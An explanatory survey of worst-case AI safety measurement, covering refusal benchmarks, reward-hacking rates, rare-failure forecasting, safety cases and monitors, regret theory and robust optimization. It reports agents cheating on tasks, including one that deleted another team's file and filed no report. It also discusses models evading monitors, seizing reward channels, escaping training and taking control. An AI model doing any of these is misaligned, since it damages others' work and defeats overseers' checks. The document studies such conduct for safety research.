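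Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to combine likelihood with severity, as safety engineers do. One of their proposals is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. The adjusted estimates of exposure are about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. The model failed to refuse hateful or toxic requests about twice as often as self-harm requests, but the estimated exposure is about six times as high. The adjusted figure is more useful than the raw rate, but it is still an average. Likelihood times severity is an expected loss, and for a catastrophe that has never happened, both likelihood and severity are largely guesses.

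Beyond worst-case norms, Navaie wants to change how researchers judge evidence. Ordinary AI research shows that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that it won't, even under pressure. Navaie would have researchers register their hypotheses in advance, publish their failures and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Standards of evidence should be stricter when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse.

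Navaie draws a comparison with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through testing alone would take three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure. Navaie offers the figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers have no stable failure statistics and no full list of ways to fail. Even so, under one of the proposed norms, any chance of catastrophe above zero is unacceptable until researchers have exhaustively analysed and reduced it. No finite number of failure-free runs can bring the upper bound on that chance to zero. Navaie accepts that tests can't fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, and aims instead for claims that outsiders can check.

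In Navaie's pilot count, four of ten papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, which gives a 95% interval of 17% to 69%. Those four were the sample's only papers on red-teaming or robustness, and the other six were on interpretability or training from human feedback. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim, but with so small a sample, the 95% interval for that share still extends to 28%.

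### What a cheating rate establishes

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is a current example of using an average to measure safety. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while defeating its purpose. The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and it was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal describes one case in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

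These figures are good evidence that some models cheat much more than others on tasks like these. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, plainly cheats more than Astra. Smaller differences are less reliable, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The mean doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, but also if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference matters greatly to a company whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan also publishes results by environment, so readers can look for such patterns. The 0.8% is also not the rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often real tasks tempt an agent to cheat in the way the scenarios do.

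The wording of a task can also matter a lot. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked an earlier Astra model to play chess in a test of its "ability", and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of ability as the model's own reasoning, it used a program in none of five games. That result is still consistent with a rate as high as about 45%, but the change from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. Whether using the program in the first 20 games was cheating or a reasonable reading of the instructions is debatable.

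A measured cheating rate also depends on how cheating is detected. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or another language model, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants opportunities to cheat, chosen so that a program can automatically detect when they are used. This makes the count more trustworthy for the planted cheats, but not for cheats that nobody anticipated.

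The inference in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is reasonable. The reverse inference, that good behavior on such tasks suggests there are no larger problems, is much weaker. An agent that behaves well on routine tasks might still cheat in a rare situation where it would gain far more, and 25 ordinary scenarios provide little evidence about whether it would.

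### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

A test with no failures can still be informative about risk if the tester can see how close each case came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to estimate the risk across far more queries than they tested. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the probability of the bad answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for each query in a small test set, then look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger.

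Their method borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, such as the highest flood in a century. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln Q(n)), and assume that for large n the score lies on a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten most dangerous queries in the test set and extend the line, so −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a bad answer 0.034% of the time and the worst in 1,000 gets one 1.8% of the time. The values of −ln Q are then 8 and 4, so the next two should be 2 and 1. That gives a forecast of 13.5% for the worst query in 10,000 and 37% for the worst in 100,000, although no query in the test came close to either rate.

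Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From at most 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

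A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average miss was even larger, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so the absolute errors were small. In a more realistic trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the team sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

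*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also distinguishes the worst query's risk from the total risk across queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops the same approach, estimating each query's risk and then the chance that the highest risk among n new queries will exceed a chosen threshold.

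Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. The straight line is a further assumption. If a model misbehaves only after some unusual trigger, and no test query comes near it, the top ten scores will show no trend towards that failure. Researchers can instead search for bad queries directly, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also miss failures, or find failures so rare that no user would encounter them.

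### Safety cases

No single test is enough for the rarest failures, so some researchers want developers to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It might combine clean test results, limits on what the system can access, and monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, along with the weaknesses of each.

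Combining evidence can support a much lower estimate of the failure rate. If tests with no failures support an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of runs with harmful actions, and a monitor stops 99% of those, the bound falls to 0.003%, or 300 failures in ten million uses instead of 30,000. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the monitor catches the failures that testing missed as reliably as it catches others. It would be invalid for a system that could tell what the monitor overlooks. Kaur suggests limiting how much confidence each piece of evidence in a safety case can support, so that nobody could claim more than the evidence justifies, but has not worked out how to combine these limits.

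Outside review of such arguments has begun on a small scale. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 argument about its own models. The reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Cotra thinks plans to audit safety cases are premature, since researchers still have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

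## What does adversarial online learning guarantee, and where does it place the adversary?

The estimates in a safety case usually depend on future situations resembling the tested ones. Adversarial online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, drops that assumption and studies programs that make a long series of decisions while an opponent sets the loss from every option. Theorists can prove that even then, a suitable program will do almost as well, on average, as if it had chosen the best single option every time.

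### Regret

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of someone who puts a dollar into one stock every morning and sees the prices of all the stocks that evening. In general there are N options, which theorists call experts or actions, and T rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner gives each expert i a probability p_t(i).
2. The adversary, who knows the learner's algorithm and everything that happened in earlier rounds, gives each expert a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1.
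3. The learner draws one expert at random, using its probabilities, and takes that expert's loss.
4. The learner sees the losses of all N experts.

The adversary can give every expert a loss of 1 in every round, so no algorithm can promise a low total loss. Theorists instead compare the learner with the single expert who turns out to have done best over all T rounds. The difference is the learner's regret:

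R_T = Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i) − min over i of Σ_t ℓ_t(i)

The aim is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013) uses the older name "Hannan-consistent" for a learner that achieves this, after the statistician James Hannan, who proved in 1957 that it was possible. David Blackwell had published a theorem on repeated games in 1956 that leads to the same result. Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 1980s, when Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the Weighted Majority algorithm, which *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) counts among the earliest work on online prediction.

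The learner has to randomize. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows why with two experts, one who always recommends A and one who always recommends B. If the learner follows a fixed rule, the adversary can predict its choice and make it wrong in all T rounds. But exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so one of them makes at most T/2 mistakes, and the learner's regret is at least T/2. Randomizing prevents this only if the adversary must set the losses before the learner's random draw. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) specifies that the adversary may use the results of past draws but not the current one.

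### Multiplicative weights

The standard algorithm, called multiplicative weights or Hedge, starts every expert with a weight of 1. After each round it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the expert's loss that round and η is the positive learning rate. It then picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, a good value for η is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 4%. An expert whose total loss is 100 more than the best expert's has about 1/73 of the best expert's weight.

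The proof follows the sum of all the weights, W, which starts at N. Write L for the learner's expected total loss and L* for the best expert's total loss. At the end, the sum is at least as large as the best expert's own weight:

W ≥ e^(−ηL*)

The sum also has to fall whenever the learner does badly, because the learner loses a lot only when experts with a lot of weight do. Hoeffding's lemma, the step behind the inequality that bounds errors on test sets, makes this exact. If the learner's expected loss in a round is m, the sum shrinks in that round to at most e^(−ηm + η²/8) times its previous size. Over all T rounds this gives

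W ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Combining the two bounds, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the first term large and a large η does the same to the second. They balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

R_T ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

This is a theorem from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. With 1,000 experts it rises only to 186, because the bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the algorithm's small regret "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning".

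The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, whereas the bound for test sets requires independent draws from a single distribution. The only distribution in the proof is the one the learner uses to pick an expert, so the learner knows it exactly.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Suppose the adversary sets each expert's loss in each round by tossing a fair coin. Every learner's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is then 5,000, while the luckiest of ten experts loses about 4,923 on average, so no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 77. If each expert's losses come from a fixed distribution instead, following the expert with the best average so far has a regret bound of roughly the same order, so protecting against an adversary weakens the guarantee very little here.

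### Learning only from the chosen action

A doctor who gives a patient one drug doesn't find out what the other drugs would have done. Bubeck, in *Introduction to regret analysis*, calls this the bandit game, as opposed to the full-information game in which the learner sees every loss. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.)

EXP3, the best-known algorithm for adversarial bandits, runs multiplicative weights on estimated losses. When it picks an action, it divides the loss it sees by the probability it gave that action, and it records zero for all the others. An action with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 10% gets an estimate of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. The estimates are right on average but very noisy for actions the algorithm rarely tries.

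This noise weakens the guarantee. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives the bound for EXP3 as √(7TN ln N). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,270, twelve times the full-information figure. With 1,000 actions it is about 22,000, which is more than the learner could lose in 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

### What low regret can hide

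Regret measures the learner's loss relative to the best expert's, so a learner can have low regret and still lose often. If all ten experts are wrong in all 10,000 rounds, the learner loses 10,000 and has zero regret. If the best expert is wrong 40% of the time, the learner can be wrong 41% of the time and still meet the guarantee. The comparison is also with a single expert followed in every round. Suppose one of two experts is perfect for the first 5,000 rounds and always wrong afterwards, and the other is the reverse. Each expert loses 5,000 in total, so a learner with low regret may also lose about 5,000, even though someone who switched experts after round 5,000 would lose nothing.

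One response is to also measure regret against a trusted baseline policy. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) requires this regret to be nearly constant, on top of the usual guarantees, because people are expected to use such algorithms where lives are at risk. Leading methods that adapt to both friendly and hostile conditions can still fall behind a safe baseline by an amount that grows like √T over T rounds. This approach requires someone to already know a safe baseline.

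The limit on losses matters even more for safety. If losses can be as large as M instead of 1, the bound is M times as large. Suppose that every round ends either in no loss or in a catastrophe with a loss of M. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee then allows about 107 more catastrophes than the best expert would have caused, no matter how large M is. *Online Learning 3*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, identifies this dependence on the range of losses as a major obstacle to using the standard theory for catastrophes.

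### Choices with lasting consequences

An oblivious adversary sets losses that depend only on the round and the learner's current action, while an adaptive adversary can also react to the learner's past actions. Multiplicative weights keeps its regret bound against both, but Arora and colleagues showed that the bound loses much of its meaning against an adaptive adversary.

In the simplest version of their example, a learner chooses between actions A and B in each round, picking each with probability one half in the first. Both actions have zero loss in that round. If the learner's first choice was A, both have a loss of 1 in every later round, and if it was B, both continue to have zero loss. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected loss is about 5,000. Its regret is still zero, because regret is calculated from the losses that occurred, and these were the same for both actions in every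 round.

Ordinary regret takes the losses that actually occurred and asks what another action would have cost. It doesn't take into account that other actions would have led to other losses. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing one action from the start, with the adversary reacting to that instead. If f_t gives the loss in round t as a function of all the actions so far, and X₁, X₂, … are the learner's actions, it is

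E[Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ_t f_t(y, …, y)

In the example, playing B in every round would have incurred no loss, so the policy regret is about 5,000, and it grows in proportion to T. An adversary can force this growth on any learner by punishing whichever action the learner is most likely to take first. With N actions, the learner takes that action first with probability at least 1/N, so the policy regret is at least (T − 1)/N.

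A learner can even achieve low ordinary regret by behaving badly. It could find an action that makes the adversary assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round, and then play it forever. Its regret would stay low because every alternative would have the same loss. Arora and colleagues comment that such an algorithm "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

A learner can keep policy regret sublinear if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds and treats the block's average loss as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a block depend on actions from earlier blocks, so they have little effect on the average when the block is long. This turns an algorithm whose regret grows like √T into one whose policy regret grows like T^(2/3). The method works for losses such as the cost of switching suppliers,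 which depends only on the previous choice, but not for permanent damage.

### Traps and mentors

Permanent damage is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and its actions change the state of its world. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow linearly with time. In one example, the agent could be in either of two worlds. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 each time, but taking action b once makes the reward 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

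Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the world resets after every episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for fairly general worlds with resets eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a stronger result for worlds with no such restrictions. To be sure of eventually learning the best policy, an agent must try every finite sequence of actions, including any that destroy it.

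One way to deal with traps is to let the agent ask for help. In Kosoy's version, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and who picks the best action with at least some small probability. If h is roughly the number of future rounds the agent takes into account, its regret grows like h^(3/4) and the number of requests like h^(1/4). For an h of 10,000, these terms are 1,000 and 10, multiplied by factors that increase with the number of possible worlds. The theorem covers only a finite list of possible worlds, each with finitely many states.

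Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change the agent's objective to the product of each round's probability of avoiding catastrophe, which is the chance of getting through all the rounds. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has an excellent average, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They also show that the total added risk and the rate of asking can both go to zero if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

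*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. Its bound on total regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, reducing the bound on average regret per round tenfold takes 10²² times as many rounds. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the bound falls too slowly to reassure anyone about a real system.

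Ebtekar and Cohen's agent assumes that rewards could be as low as some large negative number, although actual rewards are never below 0. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it can tell, a lot to lose. It gives control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls too low, and also at random times that become rarer. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that its own optimizing policy is never the first to cause any event that a sufficiently simple program could detect. The agent is a variant of AIXI, so no computer could run it exactly.

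*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always gives a reward of zero. This works when inputs come from a fixed distribution but becomes impossible when every input is very unfamiliar. All these theorems require a source of safety that the agent couldn't have discovered by trial and error. A surgeon could be that source for a surgical robot, but it is less clear who could tell a system much more capable than its supervisors which actions are safe.

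### Nature as the adversary

The adversary in this theory is nature, meaning everything outside the learner that determines its losses. Nature can choose any sequence of losses within the allowed range, but it can't see the learner's current random draw when it chooses. The standard theory assumes that the learner runs its algorithm faithfully and continues to the next round, whatever happened in the last one. It also defines success by the recorded losses, so an agent that seized its own reward channel, as AIXI might, could have very low regret. The worst-case framing of AI safety is partly about this kind of agent and partly about actions that leave no next round.

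Some safety researchers have tried to adapt the theory anyway, including Paul Christiano, who finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI (Filan 2021). His *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. In his model, an oracle, such as a human reviewer, can look at any record of what an agent saw and did and judge whether it was catastrophic. The agent can train on the oracle's judgments but can't consult it while acting. Christiano measures success by the probability of a catastrophe and, separately, by the reward if there isn't one, so that a high average reward can't make up for a catastrophe.

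Unlimited use of the oracle makes the problem easy in theory. Before each episode, the trainer searches through every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, trains the agent on that case with a reward of −1, and starts again. Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process ends if the underlying learning algorithm is competent. But the search is exponentially large. Even if the agent sees one of only two things at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of observations.

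As a practical method, Christiano suggested adversarial training, in which a second AI system looks for environments that make the first one fail. He offered no guarantee that it would find them, and didn't think the approach could work on its own. A human reviewer might also fail to recognize a catastrophic action by a powerful system, so he wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI more competent than the system in training. One commenter objected to the assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever nature does. If the oracle judges by outcomes, nature can produce a catastrophic outcome regardless of what the agent does. The oracle therefore has to judge the agent's decisions, and a catastrophic decision is harder to define than a catastrophic outcome.

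*Online Learning 2*, from the same series as the post on the range of losses, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but describes them as very tricky to meet. One condition is a training phase in which failures do no harm. An AI system that could escape from its training simulation would violate this condition.

Five years later, in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano separated out the part of the problem that regret bounds might handle. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people can keep retraining a system on its mistakes before they add up to anything irreversible. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the future, and k the number of decisions a system makes before retraining catches up. The goal is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to be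 at most of the order of

ρ k √T

If each decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, the total loss over T decisions is at most ρT. Ignoring constants, the target bound is therefore informative only when T is larger than k², where k is the number of decisions by which retraining lags. If retraining lags by a million decisions, T must be larger than 10¹². If a single decision could let an AI system take control permanently, ρ would be enormous and the bound would be useless.

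The argument for reaching this goal is partly mathematical. Christiano shows that the total loss is the sum of how much worse each decision is than the aligned one, which makes it a form of regret. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has a regret bound of this form if the loss function is convex. The loss function isn't convex for neural networks, and Christiano says only that he expects something similar to hold. The argument also needs a correct measure of how good each decision is, which nobody can compute. He deliberately left this problem open because he wanted to set aside rare disasters and work on finding a good training objective. He also warns that a low-stakes world could still be dangerous, because things might get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

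### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's programme is much more ambitious. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove a particular design is aligned, given stated assumptions. It follows the example of cryptography, where people can use a proof to see which assumptions to check, though the proof doesn't itself make a system safe. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* calls this a "desiderata-first" approach, because researchers start with precise criteria for safety and then look for algorithms that meet them.

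Traps are one of the agenda's open problems. They make ordinary regret bounds impossible, and they also make good planning extremely hard to compute, even with only a few simple hypotheses about the world. In one of several lines of research Kosoy suggests, an agent begins with actions that people already know to be safe and uses what it learns from them to find more. Theorists would compare the agent with the best policy it could have discovered safely. This is only a proposal, and Kosoy wrote in 2023 that "we still have most of the work in front of us".

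Another problem is that the real world is too complicated to be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. Kosoy's answer is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world and leave the rest to an adversary. Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved regret bounds for such agents in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible probability distributions for every action, much like an uncertainty set in robust optimization. The adversary may choose a different distribution from the set each round, in response to anything the agent has done. A self-driving car's hypothesis, for example, might specify the physics of traffic precisely but give only a range of things that other drivers could do.

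Their definition of regret compares the agent's reward with the maximin value, the best average reward that any action guarantees against the worst distribution in its set. This is a weaker standard than the best action in hindsight, but in some of these problems, hindsight regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. For a standard type of problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their bound over T episodes is about H√(S³AT), compared with about H²(SAT²)^(1/3) for the previous bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better after about 100 episodes when there are ten each of states, actions and steps, but only after about a billion when there are 100 states and the other values stay the same. The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems, and it is not known whether a fast one can match its bound.

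These bounds don't solve the problem of traps, because they apply to a standard type of problem in which the world resets after every episode. Without resets, a hypothesis that lets nature punish one wrong choice forever must allow for that punishment in every round. The maximin value in the example with A and B is then zero, so an agent that loses everything has no regret.

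## What does robust optimization protect against, and what must be specified first?

The hypotheses in Appel and Kosoy's theory resemble the uncertainty sets of robust optimization, an older method for choosing a plan when some of the numbers behind it may be wrong. The planner first specifies the set of values those numbers could take, then looks for the best plan that works for every value in the set. In the basic form of robust optimization, the planner decides once, before finding out the true numbers, whereas an online learner has many rounds in which to improve.

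### Why the best plan on paper is fragile

A linear program is a problem of choosing quantities to make a weighted sum, such as profit, as large or as small as possible, within limits that are also weighted sums. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour a week and makes tables and chairs, which take an hour each. It earns $30 on a table and $20 on a chair, and it can sell at most 60 tables. With x tables and y chairs, the problem is

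maximize 30x + 20y, subject to x + y ≤ 100 and x ≤ 60

The best plan is 60 tables and 40 chairs, for $2,600. It uses all 100 hours, because any spare time could go into another chair. Linear programs have their best solutions on the boundary of what the limits allow, where a small error can make a plan impossible. If each product could take up to 10% more or less time than expected, this plan may need as many as 110 hours. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the plan overruns in half of all weeks.

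For a linear program with decisions x, costs c and limits Ax ≤ b, the robust counterpart is

minimize over x the largest cᵀx in U, subject to Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U

where U is the uncertainty set. In effect, an adversary sees the plan and then picks the most damaging numbers in U. This looks like an infinite list of conditions, but it often reduces to a short one. In the workshop, the worst case is always that both products take 1.1 hours, so the plan only has to satisfy 1.1x + 1.1y ≤ 100. The robust plan is 60 tables and about 30.9 chairs a week, for $2,418, which is 7% less profit.

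### Ninety standard problems

Real problems can be far more fragile than the workshop example. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, begin with PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs. One constraint requires a certain sum to be at least 23.387. A commercial solver's solution meets this requirement exactly, but the sum is the difference between two totals of about 105,000. The second total depends on coefficients such as 8.598819, which probably describe some physical process and are unlikely to be accurate to seven digits. If they are off by 0.1%, that total can change by about 105, so the sum can fall short by about 450% of the required amount.

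Random errors are nearly as bad as this worst case. When the coefficients vary independently by up to 0.1%, the solution breaks the constraint half the time, and in 18% of trials it does so by more than 150%.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, used 90 NETLIB problems to check how often small data errors make a standard solution badly violate its constraints. They treated simple fractions and all the coefficients in equations as exact, since these probably reflect a problem's structure, and changed the remaining coefficients at random by 0.01%. In 13 problems, the standard solution then violated some constraint by more than 50%. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

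Protecting against errors of 0.1% made the objective less than 1% worse in every problem. The study relies on a guess about which coefficients were uncertain. Most of the 90 solutions still performed reasonably well despite errors, but a planner can't tell from a solution alone whether it is fragile.

Protection sometimes requires a larger sacrifice in performance on paper. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes an antenna made of 40 rings, designed to minimize the response to signals from unwanted directions. The standard design has an unwanted response of 0.018 on paper, compared with about 1 in the wanted direction. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the strengths of the rings, the unwanted response was between 97 and 536 in 100 simulated antennas, so 0.018 was not achievable in practice. A robust design had an unwanted response of 0.065 on paper, over three times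 that of the standard design, but it stayed close to 0.065 when the errors occurred.

### From Soyster's worst case to a budget

A. L. Soyster published the first version of robust linear programming in 1973. In the form later called interval uncertainty, each coefficient has its own range, and the plan must work even if every coefficient takes its worst value at once. The workshop's two coefficients could plausibly do this, but independent errors in a thousand coefficients would almost never all be in the harmful direction.

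Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore also use ellipsoids, which leave out the corners where every error is extreme. The planner then allows for the expected total plus Ω standard deviations instead of the worst total. If the errors follow a bell curve, Ω = 5.24 reduces the chance of breaking a constraint to about one in a million. The antenna's 0.065 comes from an ellipsoid, while interval uncertainty gives a much worse 0.110. Both designs withstood errors 20 times larger than planned almost equally well.

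Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a simpler limit in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Their adversary can push only Γ of the coefficients in a constraint to their worst values, so Γ is a perturbation budget. If δⱼ is the largest possible error in coefficient aⱼ, the constraint becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b

The resulting problem is still a linear program. In the workshop, Γ can be 0, 1 or 2. The last column assumes that the two errors are independent and that every error within 10% is equally likely.

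| Γ | Tables | Chairs | Profit | Weeks over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | $2,600 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 34 | $2,480 | 7% |
| 2 | 60 | 30.9 | $2,418 | 0% |

Bertsimas and Sim call the lost profit the "price of robustness". They also proved that when the errors are independent and symmetric, a plan that protects against errors in Γ of a constraint's n uncertain coefficients has at most an e^(−Γ²/2n) chance of breaking that constraint. To get a bound of 1%, a planner must protect against about 30 bad coefficients out of 100, but only about 300 out of 10,000, because independent errors mostly cancel.

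Errors in the coefficients may not cancel if they have a common cause. If a new employee works slowly on everything, tables and chairs both take longer, and the plan for Γ = 1 overruns. A hostile person who controls all the coefficients has no reason to change only Γ of them, so the budget protects against that person only if something limits what they can do.

### Robustness inside machine learning

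Machine learning researchers had been solving robust optimization problems for years, often without describing them that way. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by finding a line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, between them. Each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. The classifier computes w·xᵢ + b and uses its sign to predict the label. Training minimizes the total hinge loss, which penalizes wrong answers and correct answers too close to the line, plus a regularization term c‖w‖. The usual explanation for this term is that it keeps the classifier simple, so it performs better on new data.

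Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it is also exact protection against an adversary who can move the training examples by a total distance of c:

min over w, b of max over Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σ max[1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b), 0]

has the same solutions as

min over w, b of c‖w‖ + Σ max[1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0]

With ordinary distance, moving an example by d raises its loss by at most d‖w‖, so the whole budget can add at most c‖w‖. The adversary reaches this maximum by using the whole budget to move one example that is already on the wrong side of the line. The theorem assumes that no line separates the two classes perfectly, so such an example always exists.

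The shared budget matters for the same reason as Γ. If the adversary could move each of 1,000 examples by c, the regularization term could be 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues think earlier robust classifiers were too cautious because they allowed this. Their result also shows that a worst-case argument can explain good average performance. They used it to prove that support vector machines work on new data from the same distribution, by treating the test examples as slightly moved copies of the training examples.

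Adversarial training applies the same idea to neural networks. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT popularized this formulation in 2017:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The uncertainty set is a ball of small changes around each input, such as every image that differs from the original by at most a few brightness levels per pixel. The adversary picks the worst change for each input, and training minimizes the average of these worst losses. (In distributionally robust optimization, the adversary picks a whole distribution instead.)

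A neural network's loss isn't convex, so trainers can only search for the worst change and may not find it. Low loss on the changes they found doesn't prove the rest of the ball of allowed changes is safe. The ball also leaves out many changes that wouldn't fool a person, such as turning the picture by ten degrees. Christiano's version of adversarial training didn't limit changes to a ball. That is closer to what safety researchers worry about, but it makes the search far harder.

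### What the set leaves out

Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that a decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within the prespecified uncertainty set". They also separate a problem's data, which may be uncertain, from its structure, which the planner knows in advance. The workshop's owner may be wrong about how long a chair takes to make, but is assumed to know which products and limits exist.

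The worst-case framing of AI safety is largely about errors in a model's structure. When AIXI seizes its reward channel, it takes an action that the designers' model left out, which is different from a coefficient in the model having a surprising value. A misaligned optimizer may look for such actions if they lead to more of what it seeks, while the adversary in robust optimization has to stay inside the uncertainty set U.

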